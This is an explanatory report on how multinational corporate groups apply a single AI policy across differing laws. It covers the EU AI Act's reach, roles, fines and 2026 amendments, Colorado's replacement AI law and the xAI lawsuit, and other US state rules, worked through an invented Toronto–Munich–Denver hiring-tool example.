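# How multinational groups reconcile one AI policy with divergent national rules

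## Corporate groups, their AI policies and the question of a global standard

A multinational group is a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls in other countries. Many groups now have a single AI policy, a set of internal rules on how all their companies build, buy and use artificial intelligence. The laws that apply to those companies differ. The European Union has a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. In the United States, individual states pass AI laws while the federal government tries to displace them. Vietnam adopted a general AI law in December 2025, and a Canadian bill stalled. A group with offices in several of these places has to decide how far one policy can apply to all of them.

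That decision also affects people outside the group. If a company applies the strictest law it faces to all its customers and staff, that law protects people whose own government may have no AI law. If it builds a different version for each market, protection depends on where a person lives. The same question came up over the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

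### How a group is built

Each company in a group is a separate legal entity that signs its own contracts, employs its own staff and must obey the law of the country where it is based. Groups can be very large. Koo and Lajoux (2026), in *Director Essentials*, cite a study of 696 companies listed on 17 American and European stock exchanges that together owned or controlled 118,225 subsidiaries, an average of about 170 each.

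A subsidiary remains legally separate from the parent that controls it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, asked 45 jurisdictions about company groups for its *Overview of the legal/regulatory framework*. Thirty-five reported that directors owe a duty of loyalty only to the company on whose board they sit. Ireland reported that if the interests of parent and subsidiary conflict, the subsidiary's directors must act for the subsidiary. So if an American parent's AI policy would breach Irish law, the directors of its Irish subsidiary must put the subsidiary first.

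Liability follows the same lines, so a parent does not ordinarily answer for a subsidiary's debts or wrongs. Courts disregard the separation ("piercing the corporate veil") only in exceptional cases, generally ones involving fraud or some other malicious purpose. A parent does answer for its own acts. The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about paying to clean up hazardous waste. As Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* reports, the court held that controlling a subsidiary that pollutes does not make the parent liable, but operating the polluting facility does. The case does not settle liability for software, but a parent that builds an AI tool and hands it to its subsidiaries is plainly acting itself, and AI laws that put duties on developers will apply to it.

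### Why a parent wants one policy

Corporate groups exist partly to share resources. The OECD counts shared management services, common branding and common use of intellectual property among their ordinary internal dealings, and AI tools fit that pattern well. A parent can build one system and supply it to thirty subsidiaries, but if each subsidiary had its own policy, the same software would have to be reviewed thirty times.

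A single policy also saves work with outside suppliers, which provide much of a group's AI, because the group can set its terms for each supplier once. The *Global AI Ethics Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) of SAP, the German business-software group, covers suppliers' AI whether SAP embeds it in its own products, resells it or uses it internally.

The parent also needs comparable records from every company so that it can answer when a regulator or customer asks what an AI system did and who approved it. The OECD found that company law in most of the jurisdictions it surveyed gives a parent no more right to information from a subsidiary than other shareholders have. A group policy partly fills this gap by requiring every company to register its AI systems and keep logs.

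A company that breaches the AI Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the size of the fine can depend on sales outside Europe.

Central control has a drawback for the parent, though. The OECD notes that some parent boards may hesitate to take more responsibility for what their subsidiaries do, in case doing so looks like an admission that the parent is liable.

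### What a group AI policy contains

Published policies vary in tone and length, but they tend to include an inventory of systems, a list of banned uses, risk tiers, an approval process and named owners.

In practice, a group starts with an inventory of its AI systems, because it cannot classify or approve systems it does not know about. The Italian insurer Unipol's *Extract of the Policy on the Development and Responsible Use* (2025) describes a group-wide register of AI systems and their technical documentation. The business unit that proposes a system keeps its entry up to date, and a central AI control unit supervises the register. Staff may use only the systems they are authorised to use.

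Bans are the bluntest part of a multinational's AI policy. SAP's bans, which it calls "red lines", rule out surveillance that targets individuals or groups, systems that re-identify people in anonymised data, and social scoring, meaning the moral grading of people by their behaviour. They cover development, sale and internal use across the group, so an SAP company may not build such a system even in a country that permits it.

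For AI uses that are not banned, many European groups borrow their risk tiers from the AI Act. Dräxlmaier, a German car-parts supplier, sorts its AI by the Act's categories. Unipol takes its top tier from the Act but goes further than the law by adding a "medium-high" tier, for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk but that could still pose significant risks to the people they affect or to the company.

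A system's risk tier determines who must approve it. At SAP, every proposed use goes through an impact assessment at the start of development, according to the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023, updated 2026). High-risk uses need approval from a steering committee, and SAP may stop a project at that point (SAP training material). For high-risk systems that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance, Unipol also requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, signed by the chief executive or general manager.

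Panasonic's *AI Ethics* (2026) describes a central committee at the holding company and people in charge of AI ethics at each operating company, who adapt the work to their own business.

### One tool in Toronto, Munich and Denver

In an invented example, a manufacturer of industrial pumps has its parent company in Toronto and subsidiaries in Munich and Denver. Engineers in Toronto have built a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters in all three cities use its rankings to choose whom to interview. The parent company updates the software and stores the logs. Each company hires its own staff, so a rejected applicant in Munich would complain first to the Munich company, which did not build the tool and cannot change it.

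Under the AI Act, the Toronto parent is the provider, because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The Munich subsidiary is a deployer, because it uses the system in its work. The tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, which puts it in the category the Act regulates most heavily short of a ban. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *You Talkin' to Me* that EU legislators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk timetable to December 2027, which gives the group some time. Denver is in Colorado, whose legislature has passed its own AI law. Toronto's recruiters use the same tool in Canada, where a general AI bill never became law.

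### Three answers to divergent law

The group can apply the strictest rule everywhere. Toronto would build the tool to meet the AI Act, and recruiters in Denver and Toronto would follow the same record-keeping and human oversight procedures as their colleagues in Munich. In *Sustainable and responsible business conduct*, the office-equipment maker Konica Minolta describes taking this approach to privacy, with a data protection policy that went beyond the GDPR's requirements and that the group applies globally. This approach is simple to explain and audit, but it imposes costs in Denver that local competitors may not bear. It also assumes that one rule is strictest on every point, which is often false. A law that requires employers to test hiring tools for racial bias creates a need for data on race, while a privacy law elsewhere may restrict collecting that data.

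A more flexible approach is to combine a common baseline with local annexes. The baseline is the set of controls that the group applies everywhere, whether or not local law requires them. A local annex adds to the group policy or changes it for one country. All three offices would register the tool, test it and keep logs. An annex for Munich would add the duties of a deployer under EU law, and one for Denver would add Colorado's requirements for employers. Unipol works in roughly this way. Its policy binds the group's Italian companies in full, while companies abroad take on its principles and must adopt their own policy consistent with it. SAP's policy applies to every group company but does not override local law, and staff who find a conflict report it to a central AI ethics office.

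The remaining option is to make a separate version or withhold the product. A separate version is a product or process altered for one jurisdiction only. Munich, for example, might get a tool that checks applications for required qualifications but does not rank applicants. Withholding means not offering the product in that jurisdiction, in which case Munich's recruiters would read every application themselves. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, write that a company selling AI products worldwide can offer one EU-compliant product everywhere, sell compliant and non-compliant versions side by side, or abandon the EU market. Two versions can be expensive when developers have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of technology. Which choice is most profitable depends mainly on the size of the EU market and the cost of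 maintaining separate versions.

Few groups need to choose a single approach for all their AI rules. The Toronto manufacturer could ban emotion recognition in interviews everywhere, put applicant notices in local annexes and withhold one feature in Munich.

### Legal reach, company choice and copied laws

When a company outside Europe follows a European rule, people often call this a "Brussels effect", a phrase the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use the phrase loosely, and distinguishes several things it tends to cover.

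One is extraterritorial reach, the application of a law to companies or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. The law firm Cooley notes in *EU AI Act* (2026) that the AI Act has this reach, covering companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market or whose systems' outputs are used in the EU. The Toronto parent therefore has duties under the Act because it supplies Munich. Since the law requires its compliance there, that compliance is not evidence that companies follow European standards where they don't have to.

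The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard suits them. If Toronto gives Denver the Munich safeguards although no law requires it to, that is a de facto effect. A real case dates from August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to require providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed the EU's voluntary code on such marking and committed, in its support article *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, to marking the output of supported models wherever it offers Claude. The Next Web noted in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that the company could have maintained a separate compliant product for Europe. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*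 (2026) that, as a side effect, a press officer anywhere who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a human-written text may end up with a document that carries an AI mark.

Even here, some of the worldwide marking may be legal caution, because a provider cannot know whether a paragraph generated in Chicago will be used in Paris, where the Act may apply to it. Anyone who counts de facto effects therefore has to estimate how much of the behaviour the law would have compelled anyway.

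The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other countries copy EU rules into their own law. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, sorts systems by risk and uses concepts close to those of the AI Act. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the law as a clear instance of this effect. But the EU was not the only point of comparison, since Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, quotes a Vietnamese official who measured the law against South Korea's and Japan's approaches. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) also identifies many discrepancies between the Vietnamese and EU laws, and several vague points that the government has yet to clarify. A system that a group builds for the AI Act therefore still needs a separate check against Vietnamese law.

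Greenleaf adds a route through treaties and technical standards. If the EU gets its ideas into an international convention or a standard of the International Organization for Standardization, countries may later adopt them without copying any EU statute. Greenleaf also counts extraterritorial reach as one of the Brussels effects, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung use the term for changed products and copied laws. Writers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about the size of the effect.

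### What different kinds of evidence can show

The text of a law sets out what it requires, of whom and from when, but not what firms actually do. The dates can also move, as they did for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Economic theory can help predict when a single standard is cheaper than several, but those predictions need to be tested against events. Siegmann and Anderljung, for example, were writing in 2022 about a draft of the AI Act.

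Privacy law offers the longest record, because researchers have had years to measure what websites and apps did inside and outside Europe after the GDPR. Their findings do not transfer directly to AI, however, because changing a privacy notice is a much smaller job than rebuilding a model.

Case reports and interviews show how compliance staff reason and where a policy breaks down between headquarters and a local office, but they usually cover only a few firms that agreed to talk. Surveys and company disclosures cover thousands of firms but mostly capture what firms choose to write. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis that found 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, but a company can cite a law without changing its products.

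Released products are hard to misrepresent because anyone can compare what a company sells in Paris with what it sells in Chicago, and when. The reasons for any difference are harder to establish. A late European launch may reflect a legal worry, a commercial decision or unfinished engineering, and companies have reasons to blame the regulator.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote safety policies covering severe risks before most legislatures had rules for such risks, and lawmakers later drew on those policies. This reverses the usual Brussels effect, in which EU law shapes company policy.

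## What the EU AI Act requires of companies inside and outside the EU

For each AI system it runs, a group has to work out which of its companies the EU AI Act covers and which role each of them holds. The Act places its duties on individual companies, so a group's companies in Toronto, Munich and Denver can have different obligations for the same software.

### Supplying and using AI in the EU

Article 2(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, lists everyone the Act covers. Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based.

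Placing on the market means making a product available on the EU market for the first time. Putting into service, in the definition reprinted in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, means supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU. Both cover free as well as paid supply. A parent that gives its subsidiary a hiring tool has therefore put it into service. If parent and subsidiary are instead treated as one business, the group is using its own system in the EU, which also counts.

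Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, regardless of who built the software, where the servers are, or who owns the deployer. Munich would still be covered if it had bought its tool from a supplier in Singapore. A Denver subsidiary would not fall under point (b) just because its parent is German.

The list also includes importers and distributors, as well as manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024), an importer is a company in the EU that places on the EU market a system bearing the name of someone outside the EU. Munich might become an importer or distributor as well as a deployer if it passed the Toronto tool on to a sister company in Vienna.

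### The dispute over output used in the EU

Point (c) goes further and covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system itself never enters the EU. Benedikt Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* calls this a novel rule in European product law and points out that it applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

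Recital 22, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives the reason. An EU company could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and get the results back without anyone using the system in the EU. To prevent this, the recital extends the Act to foreign companies whose output "is intended to be used in the Union". The article does not mention intent. According to Bartylla, the European Parliament had put intent into a binding provision, but negotiators later moved it to the recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override it, so both the wide and the narrow reading have some support.

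The two readings differ greatly in scope. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content, made in the United States, India or China, that someone shares on social media in the EU. Point (c), read literally, could bring the original provider under the Act, but it probably would not if intent is necessary. The American law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) used the narrower wording when it advised US companies to check whether their outputs are "intended for use in the EU".

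The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) take a middle position on when the Act covers foreign companies. They state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not on its own bring a foreign provider under the Act if its system is not on the EU market. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its output will circulate in the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough. It is not covered if the content reaches the EU through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

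This helps, but the guidelines are not binding and cover only the Act's transparency duties. Slaughter and May ask what a provider must do to show that a use was unauthorised, since the Commission's separate draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that a restriction in the terms of use may not be enough.

Bartylla doubts that intent would limit the rule much in practice. Providers generally don't care where output ends up, so the intent that counts must be the deployer's or user's, and they nearly always know when they are using output in the EU. Bartylla looks for the limit elsewhere:

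- If a system controls a physical place, such as the temperature of a server farm, its output is used in that place.
- If another EU law already regulates the activity and addresses similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that other law applies. For hiring, the relevant laws are those on discrimination and data protection.
- In the few remaining cases, the output is used wherever the affected person is.

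Bartylla argues that laws such as the GDPR already balance protecting Europeans with allowing cross-border business, and that nothing suggests the AI Act was meant to upset that balance. Companies could also predict the result more easily. Bartylla would excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to keep its output out of the EU, because it would otherwise be held responsible for someone else's act. The proposal relies on rules that compliance staff already know, but point (c) does not refer to other laws, and a court might follow its plain wording.

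A group can run into this dispute without deliberately sending anything to Europe. Suppose recruiters in Denver rank applicants for a local job and save the ranking in the group's shared database. Six months later, the Munich office finds a strong candidate there and offers an interview. On the literal reading, the Denver office's use of the tool now falls under the Act. The recital suggests otherwise, because the Denver office did not intend the ranking to be used in Europe. The Commission's test is harder for the group, which can hardly call reuse unforeseeable when the database exists so that offices can share candidates. The simplest precaution is to stop the Munich office from seeing rankings made under other rules.

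### Who holds which role inside a group

The Commission's July guidelines treat a company as a provider if it develops a system in-house and puts it into service in the EU under its own name for its own use. That passage does not cover a parent supplying its subsidiaries; its examples concern software companies, media outlets and advertisers. The Toronto parent's status therefore depends on the Act's definitions, which make it the provider.

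A deployer uses a system "under its authority". In its guidelines, the European Commission takes this to mean responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, even without technical control. The same test applies in "group corporate structures", so a group's AI policy can affect which companies count as deployers. If Toronto lets each subsidiary decide whether and how to use the tool, Munich is plainly the deployer. If Toronto orders every subsidiary to use it, fixes the cut-off score and forbids exceptions, Toronto is making the decisions that define a deployer and may be one as well as the provider. Munich would have trouble showing that it is not also a deployer, since its recruiters still act on the rankings.

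A subsidiary can also become a provider. Article 25, in the amended text that the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out, lists three ways for this to happen with high-risk systems:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
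- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Of the ways a company can become a provider, giving a system a high-risk purpose is the easiest to do by accident. A Munich recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking may have done so. Slaughter and May regard it as an open question whether simply using a system this way modifies its purpose. If it does, the recruiter's employer would owe a provider's duties for a system it did not build and cannot inspect. A group policy that allows staff to use only registered tools for hiring avoids the problem.

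The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any outside supplier of its components. So if Toronto builds its tool on another company's model, it needs terms that give it enough information to comply.

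Providers outside the EU may need an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with regulators for them. Article 22 requires one before a foreign provider makes a high-risk system available on the EU market, and Article 54 sets the same requirement for general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones. A parent company in Toronto could appoint its Munich subsidiary. But a representative under Article 22 must end the mandate and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, so the subsidiary's directors could have to report their own parent company.

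Article 22 does not make entirely clear when a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative. The duty applies to systems made available on the EU market, which means supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a group could argue that sharing internal software among its companies is not commercial. The wording also does not seem to cover a provider that comes under the Act only because someone uses its output in the EU. A cautious parent with an EU subsidiary would appoint a representative anyway, since it costs little.

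### Fines and worldwide turnover

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The highest, for using or supplying a banned system, is €35 million or, for an undertaking, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. Most other breaches by providers and deployers carry the maximum of €15 million or 3% described earlier. Article 101 separately lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

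The maximum fine depends on the meaning of "undertaking". In EU competition law, the word means an economic unit, which can include a parent and all the companies it controls. The AI Act does not define it, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* takes the percentages to refer to group turnover. Suppose the Toronto group has sales of €2 billion, of which Munich accounts for €100 million. Three per cent of Munich's sales is €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply if only Munich's sales counted. Three per cent of the group's sales is €60 million. These are upper limits, and the fine itself must be proportionate.

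Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. But a small subsidiary of a large group will rarely qualify, because the EU includes the staff and turnover of linked companies when it determines whether a firm is small.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawmakers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before the high-risk rules were due to start. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Its recitals attribute the delay to technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that did not yet exist. The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

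| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance rules and duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
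| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate |

The new dates for high-risk systems are fixed, whereas an earlier proposal would have made them depend on whether standards were ready. In September 2026, Slaughter and May found that the standards and much of the Commission's guidance on how to comply were still missing.

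The amended Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date from the Act's high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep supplying identical units. If Toronto introduces its tool in Munich in November 2027, it could supply the same version to Vienna in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Groups therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. Software that Toronto keeps updating may soon lose the exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

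Enforcement began only in August 2026. National market surveillance authorities do most of it, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises certain systems. A month after enforcement began, Slaughter and May called the exceptions to the AI Office's jurisdiction untested. No authority can yet punish a company whose hiring tool fails to meet the high-risk requirements, because those requirements do not apply until December 2027.

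### What the amendment changed in substance

The European Union changed the Act's AI literacy requirement as well as its dates. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. A group can meet this requirement with training suited to each job, and has less reason to test every employee.

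The new ban covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Suppliers break it if their system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they have not put reasonable safeguards in place. A user breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. A company that offers a general image generator therefore has to check its safeguards even if it never intended this use.

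Another change affects the conflict between bias testing and privacy law. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to deployers and to other systems. But a company may use sensitive data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. It must delete the sensitive data afterwards, and no other party may receive or access it. Each company in a group is a separate legal person, so on a literal reading the Munich company could test the tool for ethnic bias but could not send the data to the Toronto company. The group would need to run the test in Munich and send only the results.

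Under the amendment, most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to machinery such as industrial pumps. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", so software that only improves a pump's efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people.

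Finally, the amendment gives the AI Office exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both. This power extends to deployers within that undertaking. Exceptions include regulated products and some systems of financial institutions. A technology group that trains its own model and builds a hiring tool on it would answer to the AI Office, even for use by its German subsidiary. The Toronto company would answer to national authorities if it built on someone else's model. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order access to systems, and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate.

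### The Munich office and the Denver recruiters

Today the Act requires little of the Munich company, which must support AI literacy and avoid the banned practices, including emotion recognition at work. Article 50 does not affect the ranking tool, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes systems that work in the background without direct contact with people. If Toronto added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would have to design the chatbot so that applicants knew they were talking to a machine.

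The requirements increase from December 2027, unless the exemption for existing systems applies. A hiring tool may still be high-risk if human recruiters choose whom to interview. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft treats a tool as potentially high-risk when it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes that decision.

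Toronto would then have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, document it, build in logging and human oversight, assess its conformity with the Act and register it in an EU database. Munich would have to follow Toronto's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and inform both applicants and workers' representatives about it. Munich can do little of this without Toronto, which writes the instructions and stores the logs, so the two companies need an agreement that gives Munich access to both.

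Now suppose Munich is short of staff, so Denver's recruiters run the tool in Colorado to rank applicants for Munich vacancies and send back a shortlist. This is the easy case under point (c) because Munich uses the output in the EU, everyone intends that, and EU law on discrimination and data protection already covers the hiring. Bartylla gives the similar example of a foreign headquarters that assesses applicants for a job in the EU.

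Identifying the deployer is harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company remains the deployer when contractors operate a system on its behalf and under its control. If Munich decides to use the tool and tells Denver how to use it, Munich keeps the deployer's duties. If Munich only asks for ten good candidates and Denver chooses the method, Denver looks like the deployer. Munich is then closer to a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether the agency uses AI. The guidelines do not treat such a company as a deployer. The group should settle this in writing before the first shortlist, because the deployer must arrange the oversight and notify the applicants.

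If a multinational group's recruiters in Denver use AI to rank candidates for a job there, and nobody uses the ranking in the EU, the EU AI Act does not apply to it. The group may still choose to have them follow the procedures it uses in Munich.

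## US state AI laws and the federal effort to displace them

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, though federal laws on employment discrimination, credit and consumer protection apply to companies that use AI. States may regulate business within their borders unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents them, and many now regulate AI. The Toronto group could therefore owe a rejected applicant in Denver a written explanation that it would not owe an applicant in Houston.

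In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The bills had become narrower, and many dealt with chatbots for children or with employers' use of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover severe risks from frontier developers' models, while the laws discussed here govern ordinary employers and consumer businesses.

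### Colorado's 2024 law and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law. Like the EU AI Act, it focused on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help make decisions about things such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included both unequal treatment and unlawful differences in results. The law also required risk-management programmes, annual impact assessments and disclosures to consumers (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

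Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Industry objected, Governor Jared Polis had reservations, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The lawsuit added pressure, but legislators had already tried to revise the law in a special session in August 2025.

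Colorado's new law omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes it as a compromise that the state's chamber of commerce and technology association supported. The sponsors kept the parts that help individuals, arguing in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home to an automated decision deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes.

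The 2024 law would have required employers to look for bias across all their decisions before anyone complained. The new law instead requires them to explain individual decisions afterwards, and it does not require a bias test.

### What Colorado requires from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make or guide decisions about individuals. Companies have duties when that output materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

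Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law lists ranking and scoring as examples, so having a person make the final choice does not by itself exempt an employer.

Tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review are exempt. General chatbots are also exempt if nobody configured or intended them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid it. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking probably loses that exemption, because the recruiter intends to use it for such a decision.

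Developers must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, where it fails, and how to monitor it and review its output. They must also report significant updates. A deployer has three main duties:

- Before using the tool, it must tell people that the tool will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside a job advertisement, is enough.
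- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out more, including the tool's name and version and the sources of the data.
- On request, it must let the person correct inaccurate data and offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. The duty to offer a review applies only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

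Developers and deployers must keep records of their compliance for three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 a company gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws. In those cases the developer and deployer each bear their own share of the fault. SB 26-189 voids contract terms that indemnify either one for its own discrimination, though both may buy insurance.

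### The attorney general's rules

The law also requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a hearing on 26 October. The signed text does not make the law's start date conditional on the rules being ready, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional.

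The main dispute is over when a tool "materially influences" a decision. In August the attorney general's office asked the public to choose between two tests. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned employers that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) objects to it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under this draft, the attorney general would presume that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the person the decision was about, the decision-maker saw the output, and the decision agreed with it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently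 reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a careful recruiter who happens to agree with the tool. That is true, but without a presumption an employer could always claim that its recruiters would have reached the same result without the tool, and a rejected applicant could hardly disprove it. Recruiters who write down their own assessment before they open the ranking would give their employer good evidence of independent judgment.

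The October draft would also require companies to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, and to give people their final rank or score on request. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of sources, and fears that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. Consumer groups argued for stronger rules, and the privacy organisation EPIC testified for them at the hearing.

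### The xAI lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the six constitutional claims xAI made against the 2024 law. xAI objected, among other things, that the law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which in its view wrote discrimination into the statute. The Justice Department intervened on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. The department did not need the order to intervene, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join equal protection cases of general public importance, and the judge admitted it on that basis.

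Three days later a magistrate judge granted a pause that all sides had agreed to. The order bars Colorado's attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. It covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same session, including SB 26-189. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

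If Colorado adopted them on 30 December 2026, xAI would have until 27 January 2027. If the court then ruled on 1 June, the attorney general could not act on violations up to 15 June.

It is less clear whether the pause protects companies other than xAI. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general as agreeing not to enforce the law against xAI. The order contains no such limit, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported it as a general pause. A company outside the case would still take a risk by relying on the order, since the parties could ask the judge to change it.

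The attorney general's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that the promise does not bind later enforcement decisions. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who made it, finishes his second and final term in January 2027.

xAI will also have to change its case. Its main target was the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has repealed. A requirement to explain a rejection is harder to portray as forcing a viewpoint on an AI developer.

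### Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and California

| State | Who is covered | Main duty | Date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Employers | No defence of "the software did it" to a discrimination claim; layoff notices must disclose whether AI played a part | 1 October 2026; more disclosure about hiring tools from October 2027 | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, for discrimination claims |
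| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers, including very small ones | No AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment; notice to staff and applicants | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights; individuals can also bring claims |
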